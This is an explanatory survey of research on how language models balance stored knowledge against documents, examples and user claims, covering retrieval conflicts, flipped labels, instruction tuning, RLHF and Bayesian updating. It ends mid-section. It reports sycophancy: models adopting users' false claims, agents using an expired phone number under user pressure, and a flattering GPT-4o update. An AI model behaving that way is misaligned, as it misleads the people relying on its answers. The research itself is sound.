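# When learned priors override supplied evidence in language models: retrieval conflicts, in-context learning and sycophancy

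## Three conflicts between what a model learned and what the prompt says

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Each prediction depends on the model's weights and its prompt. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they don't change between conversations. The prompt is everything the model receives as input: the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or tool results that other software has added.

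Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and preference optimization, which makes the kinds of response that people rate highly more likely. The facts a model can state afterwards without help from the prompt are its stored knowledge. Researchers usually call this parametric knowledge because it sits in the model's weights, or parameters (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*).

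Models can also learn from the prompt. Given a few worked examples of a task, a model can often apply the pattern to a new case with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Developers also use the prompt to supply facts, because what a model learned in training goes out of date. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and went back to Astana in 2022, so a model whose training text ended between those dates will give the wrong name unless something in the prompt corrects it. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt along with the question.

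A model's weights and its prompt usually lead to the same answer, but sometimes they disagree and the model follows its training even though the prompt holds the better evidence. A *learned prior* is what training leads a model to expect before it considers the specifics of the prompt. It may be a fact, the meaning of a label or a habitual way of responding. *Supplied evidence* is information in the prompt that bears on the answer, such as a document, a tool result, a set of worked examples or a person's claim.

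### One question, three prompts

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" With nothing else in the prompt, a capable model answers Canberra, which is correct.

A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge, as when a document containing the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" precedes a question about the capital. The prior is the stored fact and the evidence is the document. Some researchers also apply the term to conflicts between two passages in the same prompt, and to conflicts within a model's memory that surface when differently worded questions get different answers (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026). The *context-following rate* is the share of cases in which the model gives the answer stated in the prompt. People who build retrieval systems worry about a low rate, which means the model often answers from memory instead. Current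 models do not always have this problem. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 97.6 to 99.1 percent of the time. These results don't show whether a model should trust one unsourced sentence that much.

The second prompt turns the question into a labelling task. The model has to mark statements about capitals "true" or "false" after seeing examples with swapped labels, known as *flipped labels*. In the examples, "Paris is the capital of France" is labelled "false" and "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" is labelled "true". The model then has to label "Canberra is the capital of Australia." The relevant prior is the ordinary meaning of "true" and "false", since nothing in the prompt disputes the fact about Canberra. The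 examples are the evidence, and they point to "false". Researchers usually count an answer of "true" as a failure.

Two papers that test models with flipped labels score the same behavior in opposite ways. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples but not in the answer key, so a model that follows the examples gets a low score. A model that scores 80 percent with ordinary labels would score 20 percent if it flipped perfectly. On a two-label task with every example flipped, a score above 50 percent means that the model mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), a model that follows the flipped labels perfectly can instead reach 100 percent.

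The third prompt contains no document or examples. The user asks for the capital and adds, "I think the answer is Sydney." *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses sentences of this kind, and also a version in which the model first answers correctly and the user replies "Are you sure?" before endorsing a wrong option. If the model switches to Sydney, the failure is called *factual sycophancy*, which means adopting a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject. The supplied evidence is the user's claim, which is weak evidence because the user gives no reason for it. The prior is harder to identify.

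### Which way the failure runs

It is far from obvious that sycophancy belongs with the other two conflicts, because it involves the opposite error. With the document and the flipped labels, the model gives the prompt too little weight, while in sycophancy it gives too much weight to one sentence of the prompt, the user's claim. A model that ignored everything in the prompt except the question would fail the document and label tests completely but get a perfect score for resisting sycophancy. A model that accepted everything in the prompt would do the reverse.

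A single prompt can expose both errors. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CoPE-Bench, that tests each question under several conditions. In one of them, a document and a user give different wrong answers. In the running example, the document would say Melbourne, the user would say Sydney, and the model's stored answer would be Canberra. Because the three answers differ, the reply shows which source the model followed. The benchmark requires the document's answer, so Canberra is scored as stubbornness and Sydney as sycophancy. Without any intervention, a model in this condition gave the document's answer in 44.0 percent of cases and the user's in 22.5 percent. In the remaining third, it gave the stored answer or some other one.

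There are two ways to read what happens when a model says Sydney to please, or seemingly to please, its user.

On the approval reading, the learned prior is a habit of agreeing that the model picks up in post-training because people tend to rate agreeable responses highly. The user's remark then serves less as evidence about Australia than as a cue to which answer the user will approve of. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view, describing sycophancy as social alignment that has spread beyond its proper scope. The paper's definition requires that the user gives a cue, the response shifts toward it, and the shift makes the response less grounded in evidence, so neither agreement nor a factual mistake is enough on its own.

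Sycophancy can be a case of a prior overriding evidence if the prior is the habit of agreeing. This description fits best when the prompt also contains better evidence than the user's word, as in one case from *KC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that act through software tools. A database returned a valid phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly worked out that the old number had expired. The simulated user then kept insisting on it, and models such as GPT-5.1 gave way and used it in the next step of the task. The description fits the plain Sydney test less well, because there the habit overrides a stored fact, which is also a learned prior.

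Shapira and colleagues defend a different reading, based on *in-context updating*, in which a model revises its answer in response to claims or evidence in the prompt, whatever the source. On this reading, the model treats "I think the answer is Sydney" as information, much as it would treat a line from a textbook, but gives it more weight than it warrants. The user's claim then overrides the prior, which is the stored fact that the answer is Canberra. Sycophancy would be the opposite error to ignoring a good document, and in the phone number case, weak evidence would be overriding strong evidence within the same prompt.

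The two readings lead to different expectations. If the model is seeking approval, the effect should shrink when the user will never see the answer, and a friend's opinion reported by the user should have much less influence than the user's own. If the model is updating on evidence, the audience should make little difference and the apparent reliability of the source should matter a lot. In that case, making a model ignore its users' opinions may also make it ignore good documents.

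A comparison from Shapira and colleagues illustrates the second worry. They measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion, which was wrong on some questions and right on others. Claude Opus 5 went along with the user 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, against 98 percent for Sonnet 5. This does not settle which reading is right. As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, Opus 5 may just hold its first answers more firmly, which would lower both figures whatever the cause of sycophancy. Both readings could also be true, since a model could give too much weight to claims in general and a little more to its user's claims. *KC-Bench* calls the models' behavior sycophancy without claiming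 that preference optimization caused it, which seems the right default until there is evidence about causes.

### When holding to a prior is the right answer

If a document says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a model still answers Canberra, the model is correct, but many tests would penalize its answer.

Researchers use false documents so that they can tell where a model's answer came from. If the document correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital, the answer "Canberra" could have come from either the document or the model's training. A model that repeats a falsehood from the document has almost certainly taken it from the prompt. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, give this as their reason for testing models with claims such as "The capital of France is London." This method can show whether a model updated its answer, but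 not whether it should have.

Benchmarks therefore differ in which answer they reward. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, wrote fabricated passages supporting wrong answers to school science questions, told models to use only the information provided, and scored the fabricated answer as correct. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, ran newer models on items from the same benchmark but labelled the stored answer correct and the passage's answer incorrect. An earlier benchmark by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, planted errors in documents, warned models that the documents might contain mistakes, and called the ability to spot the errors counterfactual robustness.

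Instructions account for some of this. A model should say Sydney when told to answer "based only on the document", because the request is about what the document contains, and Canberra when told to use its own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata used both instructions on the same conflicts, so the right answer changes with the instruction while the document and the fact stay the same. Many real requests include neither instruction, so the model has to judge how far to trust what it has been given.

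Worked examples raise the same problem when they concern more than labels. A model that follows a prompt's new definitions of "true" and "false" makes no mistake about the world, because labels are conventions, but a model that applies a false law of physics to a question about reality does. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models consistent examples of pseudoscientific rules, with wording that hinted the rule was, for example, somebody's personal theory, and then asking a question about reality. Among the answers that matched either the real rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real one 55 percent of the time. The five other leading models in the comparison did so less than half the time, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 14 percent.

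In medicine, a model can be too faithful to the document it is given. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, replaced the treatment in summaries of real clinical trials with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas. Nine models still drew much the same conclusions about whether the treatment worked. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, the replacements raised every model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. Mo and colleagues state that following the evidence more often is not necessarily better.

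### Following, being correct and being justified

A test of this kind can measure whether the answer matches the prompt, whether it is true, or whether the evidence available to the model supported it. An answer can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another, as some invented cases show.

| Stored answer | What the prompt adds | Answer given | Follows the prompt | Correct | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
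| Canberra | One unsourced sentence naming Sydney | Canberra | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nur-Sultan | A 2023 government notice naming Astana | Nur-Sultan | No | No | No |
| Sydney, held with confidence | A user's bare guess of Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | No |
| A faint memory of a town's founding date | A reputable encyclopedia with a misprinted date | The misprinted date | Yes | No | Yes |

Scoring by outcome gets the last two rows wrong. Shapira and colleagues argue that an update should be judged by the support available when the model answers, since the model has no access to the answer key. By their standard, the model misled by the misprint behaved well because it followed good evidence, even though that evidence was wrong. The model that accepted the lucky guess did not behave well, because the guess was baseless even though it was true.

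By the same standard, ordinary learning from other people is not sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) gives the example of a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis. The patient has deferred to the doctor, but has also received good evidence. To measure deference separately from the effect of evidence, the paper uses questions about the world on which a user is very unlikely to know anything the model does not.

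A model can even update by the right amount for the wrong reason. *BASIL* (2025) compares how far models shift their probabilities with how far Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, would shift them. Some models moved too little, and adding social pressure from the user happened to bring them closer to the Bayesian answer in all but one of the comparisons. A benchmark that measured only the final error would have counted the pressure as an improvement.

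Whichever answer a model gives when it sees the document that names Sydney, it could also tell the user that the document contradicts what it has learned. Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of responses to their multiple-choice questions flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. They distinguish silent adoption, where the model gives the document's answer without comment, from flagged adoption, where it gives that answer but notes the conflict. Both count as context-following, but only flagged adoption gives the user a reason to check the answer.

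Justification is the hardest of the three measures to apply. It depends on how reliable the source is and how confident the model was beforehand, and nobody has exact figures for either in an ordinary conversation.

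## How training creates stored facts, label meanings and a tendency to agree

A model's confidence in its own answer and its readiness to take a different one from the prompt both depend on its training. In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that did come next. It does this by reducing the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word.

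A model can reduce this loss by storing facts in its weights or by copying from earlier text. Suppose a travel article opens with "The capital of Australia is". Nothing earlier in the article gives the next word, so the model can predict "Canberra" only if its weights already link that name to Australia's capital. Training on each such sentence strengthens the link. Now suppose a novel mentions an invented village, Tolmarsh, and a character in a later chapter takes "the road back to". No other book contains the name, so the model has to find it earlier in the novel. Training on passages like this strengthens the parts of the network that find and copy earlier words.

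A model can often predict text either from memory or from context. When an article about Canberra repeats the name, the model can predict the tenth mention from memory or from the first nine, with the same loss. The two methods seldom give different predictions on ordinary text, so a model's behavior when a document contradicts its stored knowledge is probably a side effect of how useful each method was when they agreed.

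Retrieved text helps a model even when the model has already trained on it. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, added retrieved passages to the prompts of models they had trained themselves. For the larger models, passages from the training data helped 72 to 92 percent as much as unseen passages did. Training on a passage evidently does not guarantee that a model can recall it.

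### What in the data tips the balance

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which features of the training data lead a model to memorize labels and which lead it to read them from the prompt. They used images rather than language, which gave them full control over what the model saw. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters with numerical labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead read its label from the prompt.

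The researchers then tested the two methods separately. For in-context learning, they gave arbitrary labels to characters the model had never seen, so it could get the labels only from the prompt. For *in-weights learning*, meaning recall of associations stored during training, they used a familiar character that was not among the first eight characters.

Models learned more from the prompt and memorized less when more of the training sequences were bursty, because burstiness makes the prompt more useful. Two other changes had the same effect by making memory less useful. One was raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. The other was letting a character have several possible labels, provided that it kept one label within each sequence.

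In these experiments every character was equally common, and no model did well on both tests. Word frequencies in natural languages are much more uneven. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the item at rank x is proportional to 1/x^α, so with α = 1 the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Chan and colleagues trained models on 12,800 kinds of character with different values of α. When all characters were equally common (α = 0), the model learned only from the prompt. At high values it memorized the ten most common characters and lost its ability to learn from the prompt. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, it did both, although it never memorized the rarer characters. The best value may differ in other training set-ups. Older recurrent networks trained on the same data never learned from the prompt.

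These results give a reason to expect that examples in the prompt will not easily change how a model interprets label words. "Positive" and "negative" are common and keep much the same meaning from one text to the next, which favors memory. But the experiment did not test this directly. When the researchers gave new labels to familiar characters, models did about as well as with unfamiliar ones. However, the scoring compared only the two labels in the prompt, so it could not detect a preference for the memorized label.

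A model's ability to learn from the prompt may also fade during training, as Chan and colleagues saw in some of their models. The same decline occurred in a two-layer transformer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025). That model settled on a hybrid strategy rather than pure recall, with the context constraining what it draws from its weights. Deliberate memorization can also weaken in-context learning, as it did when Google's Gemini Nano was fine-tuned to memorize certain data in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024). The balance between weights and prompt can also differ by item within one model. According to *Dual Process Learning* (2024), a more skewed distribution makes a model rely more on its weights for common items and more on the prompt for rare ones.

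Language models show a similar split when a document contradicts them. They prefer stored facts that they are confident about and defer to the prompt on less familiar ones. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) traces this balance to the training data, using models trained on invented biographies. The models developed it only when the data combined three features: repetition of facts within a document, a moderate amount of inconsistency between the repetitions, and a skewed distribution, with some facts far more common than others. People who prepare training data usually regard all three as flaws. Perhaps repetition teaches the model to copy from context, occasional inconsistency makes copying unreliable enough that memory is still useful, and rare facts give the model cases where it can't rely on memory. The same training dynamics appeared in the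 pretraining of real language models.

### Why reliance on the prompt rises and then falls

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning makes a model use its prompt more only at first, even though many of the training examples ask for an answer based on a supplied passage. They fine-tuned three open models, Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, on three public instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. One test used biographies of 500 real people in which a program had swapped some of the details. Another used 400 questions about passages describing fictional world events. In a third, they told the model to give a famous saying the wrong ending, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

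As Llama2-7B trained on the TULU dataset, its context-following rate rose from 30 to 60 percent, then fell to about 35 percent. On the fictional events alone, the rate rose from 40 to almost 90 percent before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept improving, so a developer who watched only those tests would have missed the change. The rate on the sayings peaked well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

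Goyal and colleagues then looked for the cause by removing parts of the training data, mostly with Llama2-7B and the Alpaca dataset. Removing the examples that mention countries or their capitals, about 5 percent of Alpaca, did not prevent the decline on a test with false capitals, so the model was not simply learning facts that contradicted the test. Keeping only the examples that came with a context, about 30 percent of Alpaca, did not prevent it either. Even training on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word, produced a decline.

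Context-following barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD once training left out the quarter of the examples that the model could predict best without their context. The decline therefore seems to come from examples whose context adds little to what the model knows, such as an overview of Lionel Messi's career followed by a question about which country he plays for. By contrast, the model needs the context when it is asked to rank players using a table of scores.

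The timing follows from how training weights its examples. Under the usual loss, each example pushes up the score of the correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p starts at 0.05 for an example that needs its context and at 0.7 for one that does not. The pushes are 0.95 and 0.3, so training mostly teaches the model to use the context. Later, when p has reached 0.95 and 0.8, the pushes are 0.05 and 0.2, and the example that does not need its context has four times the influence. Memory predicts that example's answer better than the context does, so the model can improve on it by attending more to the subject of the question and less to the passage.

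Goyal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions. They considered the probability of the document's answer as a share of the combined probability of that answer and the stored one. This share rises after the first training step and falls after the second. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning, but the researchers do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

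Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar diagnosis in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. Their tuned models became worse at using text from the user when the prompt had chat formatting, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. They traced the loss to training replies that hardly depend on what the user wrote. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found that models relied less on stored knowledge when they were trained on examples with context. This finding is compatible with the decline on context-only Alpaca, since reliance on the prompt can fall from its peak and still end higher than it would have without such examples.

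### Evidence that tuning makes models more credulous

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared four open models with their base versions, from before instruction tuning, using only the multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own. They then added a paragraph arguing for a wrong option and measured how often the model chose it. When the paragraph came in a separate user message, the tuned model chose the wrong option more often than its base version in all 12 comparisons (four models on three sets of questions), by 11 to 40 percentage points. On one set, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 53 percent for the base version and 92 percent for the tuned one.

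Susceptibility also depended on who appeared to have written the paragraph. Every base model was most susceptible when the paragraph appeared as an earlier message from the assistant. After tuning, three of the four were most susceptible when it appeared as a message from the user. Tuning did not make Llama-3-8B more susceptible to every source, since the model became 15 to 19 points harder to mislead through the assistant's messages.

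The results differ from Goyal's partly because Goyal and colleagues followed a single training run, whereas Han and colleagues compared only the start and the end. Llama2-7B started at 30 percent and ended at about 35, so comparing those two points would have shown a small rise and missed the larger rise and fall between them. Han's models also came from developers who have not disclosed how they tuned them.

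The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results. Han and colleagues told models to choose an answer "based on the document", so a model that had become better at following instructions would look more susceptible to misinformation. When they also told models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o's rate of accepting misinformation on one set of questions fell by 69 percent of its earlier level. The four open models barely changed, so it is unclear how much instruction-following explains their susceptibility. Goyal and colleagues told models to prioritize the context, but the models still came to rely on it less.

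The form of a false claim strongly affects how often models follow it. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned versions of three small models the same false facts in two forms. When the claim was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the base versions followed it 65 to 87 percent of the time and the tuned versions 22 to 37 percent. When it was a longer passage, such as one describing Messi's career in the NBA, the base versions followed it at least 98 percent of the time and the tuned versions at least 88 percent.

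So tuning can make a model more skeptical of a bare assertion while leaving it open to a developed one. This doesn't explain Han's increase, because Pandere's base models already accepted nearly all the longer passages, so tuning could hardly raise their acceptance. It doesn't explain Goyal's decline either, which occurred with full passages too. Not all tuned models are skeptical of single sentences, since the leading models in Jeripity Venkata's tests accepted one false sentence almost every time. Instruction tuning seems to have separate effects on obedience, trust in the user and the treatment of unsupported claims, and a test that mixes them can show either an increase or a decline.

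### How preference optimization produces agreement

Preference optimization also trains the model on people's judgments of whole responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

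Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined comparisons of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They used a language model to label the responses for features such as truthfulness, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. After controlling for truthfulness and other features, they found people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

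A bias in the data does not by itself make the trained model more sycophantic, because the same data can also reward accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when agreement wins. Take a prompt in which the user says something false. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, let r be the response's reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes toward high rewards. If S(0) is the probability that the model agrees before this training and S(β) the probability afterwards, then

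S(β) − S(0) = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

The covariance and the average on the right run over responses from the model as it was before the training. In words, training increases agreement exactly when the model's agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(βr) than its correcting ones. When β is small, this simplifies to

S(β) − S(0) ≈ β × S(0) × (1 − S(0)) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

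The last term sets the direction of the change. The middle terms show that the starting model must be somewhat uncertain for training to have much effect. If the model almost never endorses the false claim, S(0) is close to zero and training has little to amplify, so a well-stored fact gives some protection against learning to agree with the claim.

The rewards come from people's choices between responses. Under the standard model of such comparisons, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that a person prefers the first response, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that they prefer the first to the probability that they prefer the second. If people choose the agreeing response 60 percent of the time, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time and every agreeing response has this 0.41 advantage, training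 with β = 1 raises agreement to 27 percent and β = 5 raises it to 66 percent, so a mild preference among raters can lead to a model that agrees most of the time.

Whether weak training increases agreement depends on the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing response. If they choose it 55 percent of the time in nine comparisons and 5 percent of the time in a tenth, the average is negative, and weak training would reduce agreement even though people prefer it in most comparisons. The effect of strong training is harder to predict because exp(βr) gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few very highly rated agreeing responses can reverse the result.

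Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real rewards favor agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question in a set where the user held a false belief or challenged the model's answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. Preference optimization can evidently also teach a model to correct its users, and the reward favored correction on most of these prompts.

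People may reward agreement with a falsehood because they find it more supportive or because they share the mistake. Based on the second explanation, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, though they did not test this.

A case from a deployed model fits the conjecture. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to giving too much weight in post-training to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies to their own messages. This is one company's explanation after the event, not a controlled comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much of the change came from those ratings.

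Even if rewards for agreement cause sycophancy, that doesn't show whether the approval or the updating reading is correct, because seeking approval and updating on the user's view would both earn the reward. In their paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues accept that people's ratings reward agreement.

### How the three priors differ

A language model stores facts, label meanings and a tendency to agree in the same weights, but learns them differently. It learns a fact such as the capital of Australia in pretraining, from sentences that state it, and how well it learns the fact depends partly on how often those sentences occur. It also learns the meaning of a label such as "negative" in pretraining, but from every sentence that uses the word, so it gets far more practice with the word than with most facts. Instruction tuning tends to strengthen the label's usual meaning. A prompt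 with flipped labels, in which positive examples are marked "negative", requires the model to reverse the meaning of a common word partway through a text, which ordinary text almost never requires.

A tendency to agree doesn't favor any particular answer. It can lead a model to answer "Sydney" to one user and "Melbourne" to another, depending on which city each user suggests. Preference optimization strengthens this tendency late in training, but pretraining must already have made some agreement likely, because optimization can only amplify responses that the model sometimes gives.

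Goyal's experiment with capitals blurs this division. Instruction tuning made Llama2-7B less likely to accept a false capital from a document, even when the tuning data contained no examples about countries or capitals. The tuning had made the model more likely to answer from memory, which is also a response habit, without strengthening those particular facts. A model that answers "Canberra" when a document names another city may therefore have a strong memory of the fact, a general habit of answering from memory, or both.

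## How much evidence should change an answer

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a model's confidence in its own answer with the reliability of a source that contradicts it. If A and B are rival answers and E is a piece of evidence, the probability of A after seeing E is

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

where P(A) is the probability of A beforehand and P(E | A) is the chance of seeing that evidence if A is true. Dividing the same formula for B by this one removes P(E):

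P(B | E) / P(A | E) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | A)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the last bracket and is unrelated to the weights inside a model. It is positive if the evidence is more likely when B is true, negative if it is more likely when A is true, and zero if it is equally likely either way. The weights of independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Two newspapers that copied the same press release are not independent, so the second adds little.

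*Prior override* means giving evidence less weight than its reliability warrants, and *over-updating* means giving it more.

### One claim and four options

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.90 and option B 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for C and D together. A source then says that the answer is B. The source is right with probability r, and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. If B is true, the source names B with probability r. If A is true, it names B with probability (1 − r)/3. The odds of B against A are now

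(0.05 / 0.90) × 3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5 this comes to 0.17, so the answer should still be A, although B's probability rises from 5 to 14 percent. At r = 0.9 it comes to 1.5, so the answer should change to B, which has a probability of 59 percent against 39 percent for A. A and B are equally probable when r is about 0.86. A source with r = 0.25 is no better than guessing, so its claim should not change the probabilities.

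Sticking with A is therefore correct at r = 0.5 but is a case of prior override at r = 0.9. A model can also choose the source's answer while giving the source too little weight. At r = 0.99 the odds should be 16.5 to 1 in favor of B, but a model that ended up at 2 to 1 would still answer B. The context-following rate counts only answers, so it can't measure this error.

The example also assumes that errors are evenly spread, which real errors seldom are. Kawada and Kellis (2026) give a more general formula in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, in which the weight of the evidence depends on how often a mistaken source would name B. A claim that matches a common mistake is therefore weaker evidence than an unusual claim from an equally reliable source. For example, people who get Australia's capital wrong usually say Sydney. If 90 percent of a source's errors named Sydney, then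 even at r = 0.9 the evidence would multiply the odds by 10 instead of 27, and the answer would still be A.

### Whether models weigh a source by its reliability

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared this formula with the behavior of two small reasoning models. To estimate each model's prior, they sampled its answer to each of 200 four-option questions many times. They then told the model that a predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen a certain option, and measured how far the log-odds of that option moved. For each question the predictor always chose the same option, so only the stated accuracy varied.

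| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 99% | 5.69 | 1.95 | 4.31 |

Stated accuracy made far too little difference. Qwen chose the predictor's option 85 percent of the time when the predictor was no better than chance, up from 49 percent with no predictor. Gemma over-updated on a predictor that was right half the time and showed prior override on one that was right three-quarters of the time. Depending on which source they picked, experimenters could call the same model gullible or stubborn. (Qwen's shortfall at 99 percent may partly reflect the method, since 200 samples per question cannot register very high odds.)

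The models could move away from an option when the prompt rejected it outright. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models did not treat the choice of a predictor with 5 percent accuracy as evidence against the option it picked. They also ranked sources sensibly but adjusted by the wrong amounts. A professor's endorsement raised an option's log-odds by more than 3, a dog's raised them by a little over 2, and even one from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by 0.44.

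Training may explain why an uninformative source influences a model's answers at all. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on artificial questions until it largely ignored an uninformative source, then rewarded it for following hints from any source. The uninformative source gained substantial influence, though still less than the reliable source had. The researchers don't claim that this happened to Qwen and Gemma.

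A model can also over-update by giving its own prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis model this by multiplying the prior log-odds by a number, which is 1 for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. In arithmetic problems, nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65. With a value of 0.4, the model in the four-option example would switch to B once the source was right 51 percent of the time, instead of 86 percent, even if it gave the source the correct weight. Guo and colleagues found values close to 1 in multiple-choice tests. The results may differ because the two studies used different tasks and Guo's models reasoned in writing before they answered.

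A model that correctly rejects a claim may still rely on it later. Kawada and Kellis found that, on some logic problems, models correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem.

### Two standards for the size of an update

Most evidence has no stated accuracy, but researchers can use a model's own probabilities to judge how much weight it deserves. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, gave models evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers" before the words "My favourite author is". They measured how much more likely the evidence was, under the model's probabilities, if the author was Jane Austen than if it was William Shakespeare, and how far the evidence actually moved the odds between the two authors. Under Bayes' rule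 these amounts are equal. For two sizes of model from each of five families, the actual change grew only 0.30 to 0.48 times as fast as the expected one, so the models updated too little relative to their own probabilities. The ratio was generally closer to 1 for larger models, but the largest had under 15 billion parameters and none had gone through post-training. The models also assigned low probability to many of the evidence sentences whichever author followed, which may have contributed to the result.

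The other option is to compare a model's updates with the truth. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain kind of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and asked for a new probability after each. Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made larger updates than the outcomes justified. Qwen3-30B's updates were about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning first. The only model whose updates were statistically indistinguishable from the right size was one the researchers had trained to state accurate probabilities. The order of the results also mattered, and some models gave extra weight to whatever came first.

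These findings are compatible, because a model can update less than its own probabilities imply and still update more than the facts support if it overestimates how much the evidence reveals. The size of the error can also change during an interaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B updated its beliefs in repeated games by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little in later ones.

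### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Worked examples are evidence about which task to do. Many researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference over the tasks that a model met in training:

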